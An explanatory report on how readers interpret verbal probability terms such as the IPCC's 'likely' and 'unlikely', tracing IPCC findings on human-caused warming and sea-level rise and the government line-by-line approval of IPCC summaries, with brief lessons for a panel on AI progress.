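The researchers measured how far a reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, which is an overlap of 53%.

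| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the participants with the link opened the table, and those who did looked at it for about two statements in eight. Providing the numbers helped very little unless readers could see them without opening the table.

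The intelligence scale's figure for the word alone was 59%, compared with 21% for the IPCC's terms without guidance in the American survey. The participants and subject matter differed, but the intelligence scale probably did better mainly because its ranges are closer to what people already mean by the words. On these figures, choosing sensible ranges could matter at least as much as printing them. A new body can do both, but the IPCC would have to give up comparability with its earlier reports to change its ranges.

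The way a range is written also affects how readers interpret it. "Greater than 66%" doesn't state where the range ends, and some readers of the IPCC's scale may assume it ends where "very likely" begins. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers' estimates drifted less towards the middle when the text gave both ends, as in "66–100%".

The order of word and number also matters, according to research described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Psychologists gave people a set of possible outcomes and asked which one fitted a description. Given "unlikely" or "unlikely [20% chance]", people tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. With "20% chance [unlikely]", this tendency disappeared. Readers seem to give most weight to whatever comes first, which is a reason to put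 the number before the word.

### What "unlikely" draws attention to

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but make readers think about different things. "There is a small possibility of flooding" makes people think about how a flood could happen, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think about why it won't. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this difference, with 4,150 participants.

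In one experiment, 481 British residents read statements about the climate that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The "unlikely" group put the probability slightly higher, at 24% compared with 19%. Yet when participants had to choose a reason to complete a sentence about flooding, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason against a flood, compared with 20% of the other group.

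The participants also looked at a graph of sea-level projections and picked a rise that fitted the phrase they were given. Of those given "unlikely", 60% picked a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". Poor graph reading does not explain these choices, because the 86% of participants who answered all three questions about the graph correctly picked such values just as often as the rest.

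"Unlikely" also made scientists seem to disagree. Participants imagined a round-table discussion in which a scientist described a particular temperature rise as "unlikely", and 48% thought that this scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the phrase was "a small possibility". This reading is natural in a discussion, where people often say "unlikely" in reply to somebody who has just suggested the opposite, so Juanchich and colleagues repeated the comparison with newspaper headlines. Readers still thought that fewer scientists would agree with an "unlikely" projection, though the difference was large for rising temperatures in Australia and small for falling rainfall in Africa.

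Saying that warming will "likely" not reach 3 °C does not fully solve the problem, because it had much the same effect as calling 3 °C "unlikely". A plain "10–33% probability", like "a small probability", directed readers' attention to the chance that warming would reach 3 °C. It is less clear whether this affects concern about the climate. The wording made no difference to concern in this experiment, but in the next one, readers of a temperature projection were more concerned when the wording was positive.

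There is also some evidence that such wordings affect decisions. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which players who heard that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than players who heard that it had "a small probability". This is awkward for the IPCC, which reports on rare disasters, because its terms for low probabilities are all negative. A 10% chance of a catastrophe can be a very good reason to act, but the official wording leads readers to think about why it may not happen.

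### Severity, language and confidence

The same word can also suggest a higher probability when the outcome is worse, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner showed in 2011. The effect is difficult to isolate because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones, and readers lower their estimates for rarer events. "A small chance" of going blind from a drug suggests a lower figure than "a small chance" of a headache because blindness is much less common. A panel cannot easily predict the net effect of severity and rarity on readers' estimates. Readers may assign different probabilities to an "unlikely" crop pest and an "unlikely" collapse of an ocean current, although the scale gives both the same one.

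Translation adds another source of error. *Lost in translation?* (2013) compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's terms. British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official ranges, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and also varied more from person to person. In the international study, interpretations in different languages moved closer together when each sentence included the range, probably because numbers need no translation. This may be the best argument for an intergovernmental body to use the combined format, since its delegates will otherwise be agreeing to statements whose meanings differ slightly between languages.

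The IPCC's confidence levels further complicate how readers interpret its probability terms. As the previous section described, even IPCC authors moved their estimates towards 50% when "likely" came with "medium confidence". Kause and colleagues cite earlier work which also suggests that a statement of confidence changes how probable an event seems. If the authors had already chosen "likely" over "very likely" because the evidence was thin, readers who lower their estimate for "medium confidence" are counting the same weakness twice.

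### Wide ranges read as ignorance

A forecaster can give a wide range to be nearly certain of being right, but many readers take the width as a sign that the forecaster knows little. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, showed students and online workers two forecasts from invented teams of scientists. For instance, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the other 2.2 to 5.4 °C.

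When the researchers asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most people chose the narrow one (2.2 to 5.4 °C) over the wide one (1.1 to 6.4 °C). That is a reasonable answer, since experts can usually be more precise than novices. They asked other participants which forecast was more likely, or more certain, to be correct. Only about 40% chose the wide one, which is the only logical answer because its range includes every temperature in the narrow one.

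The IPCC often widens a range so that it can attach a stronger word to it. For example, it might say that sea-level rise this century will "very likely" exceed a modest figure and will "likely" fall within a narrower band. Readers who associate width with ignorance could take the first statement as the weaker one, even though the IPCC is more confident in it. However, these experiments tested ranges of temperature and sea level, not ranges of probability such as "66–100%". They also placed two forecasts side by side, which draws attention to a difference in width that a reader who sees only one range could not notice.

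### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live *BBC News* website. Participants read a short news-style text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

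Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. A reader with average trust would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 44th with the range and about the 29th with the sentence. Trust in the people behind the figure hardly changed with the range (0.03) and fell slightly with the sentence (0.21).

Readers learned from the sentence that the figure might be wrong, but not by how much, so it gave them less information than the range did. The result therefore does not show that words in general reduce trust and numbers do not. "Likely", with a published scale, is a different kind of statement. A vague word can also leave readers unaware of any uncertainty, as happened when the text read "an estimated 116,000".

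One of the online experiments used migration figures, a subject on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but the added uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article reporting that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

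All of these were official statistics with modest margins of error. A panel that gives a 75% probability on a disputed question is admitting much more uncertainty, and readers have less reason to trust it to begin with. The migration experiment is therefore only limited evidence that such a panel could admit its uncertainty without losing readers' trust.

The kind of uncertainty may matter more than the amount. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, gave a representative sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Giving both a best case and a worst case increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, while giving only a worst case did not. The gain disappeared when the text went on to admit that storm surges could cause damage nobody could predict, as the researchers explain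 in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

In Stanford News (2019), the team suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. This is probably sound advice on persuasion, but an expert panel should be wary of it. The unquantifiable factors are sometimes the most dangerous, and a reader who trusts a forecast less after learning about them has arguably understood it better. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. If people had never considered that a figure might be uncertain, it is reasonable for them to trust it less once they know.

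### Ministers and their advisers

Ministers read reports under different conditions from these subjects. They have advisers who know the scale, they can ask what a sentence means, and they have more at stake than the subjects, who were paid $10. Most of the errors that come from not consulting the table should disappear once an adviser explains that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

Expertise does not fully prevent misreadings, though. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, experts working on IPCC reports gave probability ranges for eight combinations of likelihood and confidence terms. Of those who identified with a single discipline, 29% gave no range that fell wholly inside the official one. Knowing the scale may also do little to reduce the effects of "unlikely", since people who understood the sea-level graph well were as prone to them as everyone else.

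Researchers can get access to policymakers. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports interviews with 217 participants from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The researchers asked participants how much warming they expected by 2100, then tested their responses to climate model projections. Interpreting "very likely" is a different task, but the same people could have done both.

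IPCC authors disagreed about how much the experiments with lay readers should count. When the international study appeared in 2014, one author, Shreekant Gupta, said that the IPCC would do well to consider it carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none had raised a serious objection.

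His argument is weaker than it looks because people generally assume that others use a word as they do, which Budescu and colleagues call an illusion of communication. Two delegates who take "likely" to mean 55% and 85% can both approve the sentence without noticing the difference. One would therefore expect silence in the room whether or not they had understood each other.

How much a misreading matters depends on the decision. Suppose experts are 95% sure of something and write "very likely", and a minister will act if the probability is at least 70%. A minister who takes the term to mean 86% has misread it by the experiments' standard, but would still act, as the experts might expect. One who takes it to mean less than 70%, as the lowest quarter of the Illinois subjects did, would wait. If the threshold were 90%, both would wait, a mistake that an adviser could prevent by telling them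 that "very likely" means at least 90%.

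## Two IPCC findings: human influence on warming and sea-level rise

The IPCC returns to the same questions in each assessment, so anyone can follow how the wording of a finding changed with the evidence. Its finding on human influence on warming went from "likely" to "unequivocal" in 20 years. Its 2007 range for sea-level rise left out the most dangerous process because the authors could not agree on a number for it.

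### From "likely" to "extremely likely"

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had little observational evidence that people were changing the climate. Its second, in 1995, found a "discernible" human influence. Governments and scientists argued over that word, as the next section describes. Neither report put a probability on human influence, but the next three did.

| Report | Key words | Cause | How much of the warming | Probability |
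|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | "likely to have been due to the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations" | Greenhouse gases | Most | 66–90% |
| 2007 | "very likely due to the observed increase in anthropogenic greenhouse gas concentrations" | Greenhouse gases | Most | Above 90% |
| 2013 | "extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" | All human influences | More than half | 95–100% |
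| 2021 | "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | All human influences | Not stated | None given |

The evidence in 2001 came largely from comparing climate models with the temperature record. Researchers ran the models with only natural influences (the sun and volcanoes), and then with human influences added. The *Summary for Policymakers* (Albritton, Allen and colleagues, 2001) reported that the runs with only natural influences did not reproduce the warming of the second half of the twentieth century, and that the runs with both kinds of influence matched the record best.

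The climate also varies without any outside cause, and the models might have underestimated how much. When researchers doubled the estimated variance to allow for this, the human signal still stood out, according to a history of the finding by the IPCC (2007). Other doubts kept the finding at "likely". Researchers did not know very precisely how strongly the sun, volcanoes and aerosols (fine particles, most of which cool the planet) had affected temperatures, and estimates of their share differed from model to model. Because the 2001 scale capped "likely" at 90%, the word also meant that the IPCC was no more than 90% sure.

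By 2007, researchers had longer records and many more simulations. The IPCC (2007) compared 58 runs of 14 models that included human influences with 19 runs of five models that did not, and only the first group reproduced the warming observed on each of six continents. Researchers had also found human influence in ocean temperatures, temperature extremes and wind patterns. The IPCC allowed for the possibility that the models responded too weakly to changes in the sun, and still chose "very likely".

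An IPCC (2013) press release said the finding rose to "extremely likely" because of better observations, better models and an improved understanding of how the climate responds. But the claim had also changed, as Common Dreams' *Global Warming* (2013) explains. The 2007 sentence covered only greenhouse gases, while the 2013 sentence covered all human effects on the climate, including the cooling from aerosols. Greenhouse gases alone had probably caused more warming than thermometers recorded.

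The 2013 summary's best estimate, quoted by RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, was also that the human contribution was similar to all of the observed warming. One study from the previous year had put the human share at 50 to 150%. The share can exceed 100% because natural factors may have cooled the planet slightly, offsetting some of the warming people caused.

Readers therefore shouldn't attribute the move from 90 to 95% to new evidence alone. The IPCC's 2013 *Technical Summary* warns that its uncertainty terms are difficult to compare with those of 2007, partly because the rules for using them had changed.

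### From a probability to a fact

The 2021 sentence gives no probability and makes a smaller claim. It omits "more than half", so it is true if people caused any of the warming, which is much easier to be sure of.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best estimate of the human share is 100% of the observed warming, with a standard error of 20 percentage points and a normal distribution. The chance that the true share is below half is then about 1 in 160, which would justify calling it "virtually certain" that humans caused more than half of the warming. The chance that the share is below zero is about 1 in 3.5 million. With the same evidence, the IPCC could state as a fact that humans contributed to the warming, and would still attach a probability to the claim that they caused more than half of it.

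The IPCC had separated the two claims before. Its 2013 press release called human influence on the climate "clear", with no uncertainty term, and in the next paragraph called it "extremely likely" that this influence was the dominant cause. In 2021 the IPCC still used probability terms for harder claims, such as its finding that greenhouse gases were "very likely" the main driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979. The last step, to an unqualified statement, therefore required both overwhelming evidence, as the IPCC's rules specify, and a sentence that left out the amount.

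*Uncertainty* recounts that Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" at the approval session, and that India thought the confidence and likelihood differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The compromise replaced "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land, which made the claim more specific without weakening it.

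During the same session, the Saudi delegate argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". The delegate seems to have confused a share with a probability, a mistake that a careless reader could also make with METR's 80% figure.

Before 2021, the graded findings let governments that required different levels of probability act at different times. A government prepared to act at 60% could do so in 2001, and one that wanted 90% could act in 2007. If the IPCC had published only statements of fact, both would have waited until at least 2013. Some governments acted before the IPCC had put any number on human influence. Its 1995 finding contributed to the negotiation of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries.

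When a claim is true, evidence for it tends to accumulate, and a careful panel will usually raise the probability it assigns to the claim. The three upward steps therefore don't show that the IPCC started too low.

### The ice missing from the 2007 range

Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves along the coast hold it back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy those shelves, and added that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

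*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC handled this warning. The first three assessments called a large Antarctic contribution within a century "unlikely", of "low" likelihood and "very unlikely", respectively, and left rapid changes in the ice out of their projection tables. The 1995 report treated an unknown probability as a low one, even though it stated in the same passage that lack of knowledge made the risk hard to quantify.

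Then the ice began to behave in ways the models could not explain. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The authors of the 2007 report could no longer trust the models over periods of decades. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, list four options that they had:

- use the ice-sheet models anyway and explain their faults
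- print several rough estimates made by simpler methods
- present the calculable part of the rise as a probable minimum
- publish a range for the calculable part and assume that the flow of the ice sheets would stay roughly constant.

The IPCC considered rough estimates of the effect of future rapid changes in ice flow, but left them out of its projected range because the research was only just appearing and had not yet passed peer review. The range was 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The summary's table labelled it a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text added that the IPCC could not rule out larger values, estimate their likelihood or give an upper bound. The full report's chapter on projections included an illustration in which ice flowed faster as the world warmed, which added as much as 17 cm. That would have raised the top of the range to about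 76 cm, but the IPCC did not include it in the totals.

### Whether a caveat is enough

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill et al., 2007) argued that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer was a lead author of several IPCC reports. The paper, excerpted at length in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, points out that the 2007 range was narrower than the 2001 range and that its upper end was lower. A reader comparing the tables would have concluded that the danger had shrunk and that scientists had become more certain, when new observations had made them less certain.

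They expected policymakers to focus on the printed numbers and forget the caveats. They also thought the IPCC could have told readers more, for instance by asking ice experts for their own probabilities in a structured survey. In their view, scientists assessing the ozone layer had made a similar mistake. Models from the 1970s and early 1980s left out chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted, and those reactions turned out to cause the ozone hole.

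Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and colleagues replied in *Science* that the criticism was misleading, according to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed to the caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that a number in a prominent table and a qualification in the text do not carry equal weight, and that people often cited the 59 cm as a maximum without qualification. In an interview for Peck's *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process* (2007), Oppenheimer gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of ambitious climate policy, who was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was not a major problem.

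Solomon's side was right that the information was there, and some expert readers used it. A British assessment in 2009, for example, built its own high-end case for contingency planning. But later evidence favours Oppenheimer's account of how most people read such a table. The 2013 report gave a "likely" range for sea level and warned, in the text and beneath the tables, that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the report's figures and had no IPCC author to advise them. Four considered an extra Antarctic contribution, but only one of those four cited the IPCC's warning as the reason.

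The same five assessments, written by specialists to guide coastal planning, also misread the range. The 2013 report meant that there was about a one-third chance of a result outside it, but four of the five took that chance to be 10%. If half of that one-third chance lies above the range, a planner who made this mistake would have put the chance of sea level rising above the range at 5% instead of 17%.

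### Erring on the side of least drama

In 2013 Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, offered a more general explanation. They argued that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Hansen (2007) had already described a "scientific reticence" about sea level, but a general fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions. Brysse and colleagues wanted to explain why most of the errors seemed to be underestimates.

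They argue that public criticism pushes scientists the same way. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that for many climate scenarios scientists' own best guesses were worse than those in the IPCC report.

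Past projections give the thesis some support. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. However, the 1990 projections were too high for both sea level and temperature, and later temperature projections were about right. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few studies, some of which used much the same data.

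Several of the 2007 authors said that leaving out rapid ice flow had been the best judgement possible at the time. RealClimate (2019) finds the thesis unconvincing and attributes the examples to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, the 2007 authors left out rapid ice flow because they could not calculate it, and they would have left out a harmless process for the same reason.

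The findings on human influence fit RealClimate's explanation better. The conclusion that people were heating the planet was dramatic and brought some of the scientists fierce personal attacks, yet the IPCC strengthened it in every report as the calculations improved. This doesn't refute the thesis, since a dislike of drama could have slowed each step. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* finds that the 2013 projections agree closely with the sea level observed since 2007, which also counts against a lasting bias in the central projections.

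None of these comparisons tests the most important forecast, that of ice-sheet collapse, because a collapse might not begin for decades. Observations have not yet contradicted the 2007 range. The Antarctic Environments Portal puts the recent rate of sea-level rise at about 4.7 mm a year, and a century at that rate would bring 47 cm, which is within the range. But the rate has more than doubled since the early twentieth century and is still increasing. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) reports that ice sheets contributed more than glaciers between 2006 and 2018, and four times as much as they did in the 1990s.

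The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If scientists avoid drama, they should raise their estimates. If they leave out a process because they cannot calculate it, raising the estimates will not help, and the report needs to cover that process separately.

### A severe case outside the likely range

The likelihood scale worked well for human influence because the IPCC could say how probable the claim was. In 2007 it could not do this for rapid ice flow, and left it out of the numbers that most people read. A panel on AI acceleration could make the same mistake. Its members might agree that the rate of progress will likely double or triple, but disagree completely about the chance of a far larger jump. If they published only the range they agreed on, many readers would assume that a tripling was the worst case.

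In its 2021 report, the IPCC tried to prevent this by combining several probability distributions for sea level, based on different ways of modelling the ice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one method puts the middle two-thirds of its probability between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and another puts it between 0.6 and 1.0 metres. A rise of 0.5 to 1.0 metres is then likely whichever method is right. The IPCC built its combined range this way, so the range was wider where the methods disagreed more.

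The IPCC produced two sets of sea-level projections. The first covered only processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence, and it gave the official "likely" ranges, which run from 0.28 to 1.01 metres of rise by 2100 depending on emissions. The second added a survey of ice experts and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea once the floating ice shelves have gone. The IPCC had low confidence in these results and gave them no likelihood term, but printed them beside the others in the main tables and figures.

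The Summary for Policymakers shows the upper part of the second set as a dashed line, labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". A storyline describes a chain of physical events without giving it a probability. In this one, strong warming, early loss of the ice shelves and rapid retreat of the ice behind them could together add more than a metre to the rise by 2100. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the summary's warning that, under very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out".

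The IPCC defines low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those whose probability is low "or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues say that for the ice the second part of the definition is the important one. The label is unfortunate because few readers will guess that "low-likelihood" can mean that the likelihood is poorly known. It repeats the error of the first three assessments, although the accompanying text does not.

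There are many disasters that nobody can rule out, so a storyline also needs to meet some criterion for inclusion. A physical mechanism, a published model and a survey of experts supported this one, and planners can revise such scenarios as research proceeds. In 2017, a US government task force used 2.5 metres by 2100 as its highest scenario, then lowered it to 2 metres based on the IPCC's 2021 report. A later high-end estimate by van de Wal and co-authors (2022) is lower still, at up to 1.6 metres under very high emissions.

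When the 2021 report was written, there was only enough research for low-confidence projections under two scenarios, low and very high emissions. Current policies lead somewhere between the two, and for that path the IPCC could not say when ice collapse might become a major factor. It is also not yet clear whether planners will use the storyline more than they used the caveats. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* urges the IPCC to keep such extreme risks in its next assessment's Summary for Policymakers, whose wording governments will have to agree to.

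## Government approval of IPCC summaries, line by line

Scientists draft the Summary for Policymakers, but it becomes final only when governments have agreed to every sentence. Under the IPCC's rules, the Working Group's co-chairs are responsible for the drafts. Governments comment on them twice in writing and then send delegates to an approval session. Because every government may attend, the full Panel cannot change the summary afterwards and can only note substantial disagreements and accept the text.

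Governments have less control over the other parts of an assessment.

| Document | Procedure | What governments can change |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Approval, line by line | Any sentence, if the result still agrees with the chapters |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report (30–50 pages) | Adoption, about a page at a time | They note where changes are needed, and the authors make them |
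| Chapters | Acceptance as a whole | Very little in practice; the lead authors are responsible for the content |

The chapters and the summary must also agree. Governments may approve only a summary that is consistent with the facts in the chapters. After approval, however, the authors may have to adjust the chapters to match the summary, and must list those changes in writing. Outsiders who see a chapter change after the session can easily suspect interference, as happened in 1996.

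Experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft of a report, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks to review the second. Governments then comment on the revised summary. If that round also takes eight weeks, the reviews alone last almost six months, and the authors need more time to revise after each one. The approval session usually takes a week, or two if it is held online.

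### How delegates settle a sentence

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how a session handles each sentence, drawing partly on meetings she observed between 2014 and 2022. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors and the chair, and work through the draft with tracked changes. A sentence stands if nobody asks to speak. When delegates object, the authors explain the evidence or suggest other wording.

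When that fails, the chair can send a few dissatisfied delegations into a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many delegations are dissatisfied, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in a separate room and can go on for days. A delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country run the group. They take any agreed wording back to the plenary, where silence counts as consent.

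If a few delegations still object, the IPCC can record their disagreement in the summary (for example, in a footnote) or in the report of the meeting. Delegates usually prefer the meeting report because they don't like their country being named in the summary. If many object, governments can agree to delete the sentence.

Under the rules, a single country cannot block a sentence, because the others can approve it and note the dissent. But Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who was a lead author at the Berlin session described below, says in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that one country's dissent is enough to halt the whole process until the others appease it. Late on the last night, deleting a sentence is probably much easier than persuading a government to accept a footnote recording its dissent.

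Authors can refuse a change that would make the summary inaccurate or inconsistent with the chapters. A background paper for an IPCC meeting on communication says that scientists have the last word, but acknowledges that delegates may add ambiguity to reach a diplomatic compromise. In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, then a co-chair of Working Group II, compared the arrangement to a pair of valves. Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. Authors therefore cannot always keep an accurate finding in the summary.

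Authors can also threaten to leave. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed the next day. De Pryck explains that authors also use governments' written comments to work out which statements will cross a "red line", and may censor themselves before the session starts.

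### Madrid, 1995: "discernible"

The Madrid session lasted three days and brought together 177 delegates from 96 countries, 28 scientists representing the chapter authors, and 14 people from non-governmental organisations. One of these organisations was the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. Its representatives worked closely with the delegations of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil and gas exporters, according to John Houghton, the British scientist who co-chaired the session and wrote about it in *Nature* in 2008.

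Delegates argued longest over two sentences. The first was about studies that compared the observed pattern of temperature change with the pattern that models predicted from greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols. The draft said that "more convincing evidence" of a human effect was emerging from these studies. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "some preliminary evidence", and pointed out that the draft of Chapter 8 had used the word "preliminary". Every other delegate who spoke opposed the change. After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording that the two countries dissented. They later asked the IPCC to withdraw the footnote.

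The second sentence was the main finding. Houghton gives the draft as "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia thought this far too strong. For more than an hour, delegates considered whether the "weight" or "preponderance" of evidence "indicated" an influence, and whether to call that influence "appreciable", "measurable" or "detectable". Very late, the British delegate proposed "discernible" instead of "appreciable", and the room applauded. The meeting ended at 12:20 a.m., ten minutes before the conference centre was due to close.

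Houghton thought the session had made no unsatisfactory compromises. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Madrid 1995*, describes "balance" as a concession to the Saudis and "suggests" as a weaselly word. If Houghton quotes the draft correctly, both words were in it before the session began. "Discernible" is weaker than "appreciable", since an appreciable influence is large enough to matter and a discernible one need only be detectable. It may also have been more accurate, because matching patterns is better evidence that people have influenced the climate than of how much they have influenced it.

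Chapter 8 then caused a separate dispute. Before the session, several governments, especially the United States, had noticed that the chapter's opening summary was not entirely consistent with its closing conclusions. Many other countries agreed, and the plenary accepted their request for revisions. The published chapter therefore differed from the draft delegates had seen in Madrid.

In June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had altered the chapter after its formal approval. He said he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". The IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, and the two co-chairs of the session replied that the authors had followed the rules. For months afterwards, the Global Climate Coalition campaigned against Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author. The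 American Meteorological Society published an open letter supporting him and the IPCC.

In the IPCC's terms, Seitz was wrong to speak of approval, because governments accept the chapters rather than approve them, and in this case governments had asked for the changes. Readers of the *Wall Street Journal* had little way of knowing this. Authors must now list such changes in writing, which would make a similar accusation easier to check.

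### Berlin, 2014: emissions by country group

In April 2014, delegations from about 195 countries met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary on cutting emissions. The draft included graphs and text that sorted countries by region and by income. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) counts three figures and ten figure panels on emissions by region or income group that were removed. RenewEconomy reported that the approved summary gave only global totals. Sources close to the session told the Center for American Progress that Saudi Arabia had objected to the income categories, with support from India, Egypt, Venezuela, the Maldives and others.

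One deleted finding was that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for 75% of the rise in global emissions between 2000 and 2010. When it was deleted, governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and readers could have taken the figure as a reason to put limits on those countries.

There were also scientific reasons to be wary of the categories. A Princeton press release carried by Energy Daily explains that some countries' incomes change quickly, that a few large countries can dominate a group's total, and that the results depend on which year's incomes are used to sort the countries. These are good reasons to print the 75% figure with a warning, or next to a figure based on a different grouping. Deleting it kept both the finding and the warning out of the summary.

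Stavins was one of two authors mainly responsible for the section on international cooperation. The plenary reached it at about 10 pm on the last Friday, and delegates were unwilling to discuss the draft. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable text. Several members identified themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks and would not accept anything inconsistent with their negotiating positions. Stavins estimated that the group removed almost 75% of the text. The plenary approved the rest at about 3 am.

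Mach and colleagues compared matching paragraphs in the draft sent to governments for comment and the final summary, and measured a 66% cut, from 677 words to 233. One contested paragraph dealt with the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol.

In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up in Resources, Stavins wrote that governments had deleted the passages for reasons other than doubt about the science. In his letter to the co-chairs, he blamed the procedure rather than the delegates, because it required negotiators to approve a critical assessment of research on their own negotiations. He called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

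In the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), the co-chairs replied that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the deletions had not affected the chapters or the Technical Summary. Stavins had already said the same about the chapters, and he urged the IPCC to direct the public to them. The chapters are a safeguard because anyone can still look up the missing findings there, but far more people read the summary. The authors' agreement counts for less, since by the early hours of Saturday they probably had to choose between a short section and none.

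Some of the report's other authors thought approval was worthwhile despite its drawbacks. In *Political implications of data presentation*, published in *Science*, a group led by Navroz Dubash of the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi argued that approval gives governments a measure of ownership, which distinguishes an IPCC summary from many other technical reports, and that shielding the text from governments would make it less relevant to policy. The political scientist David Victor, however, told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics". He saw no way to fix this and suggested that the public look more to national assessments.

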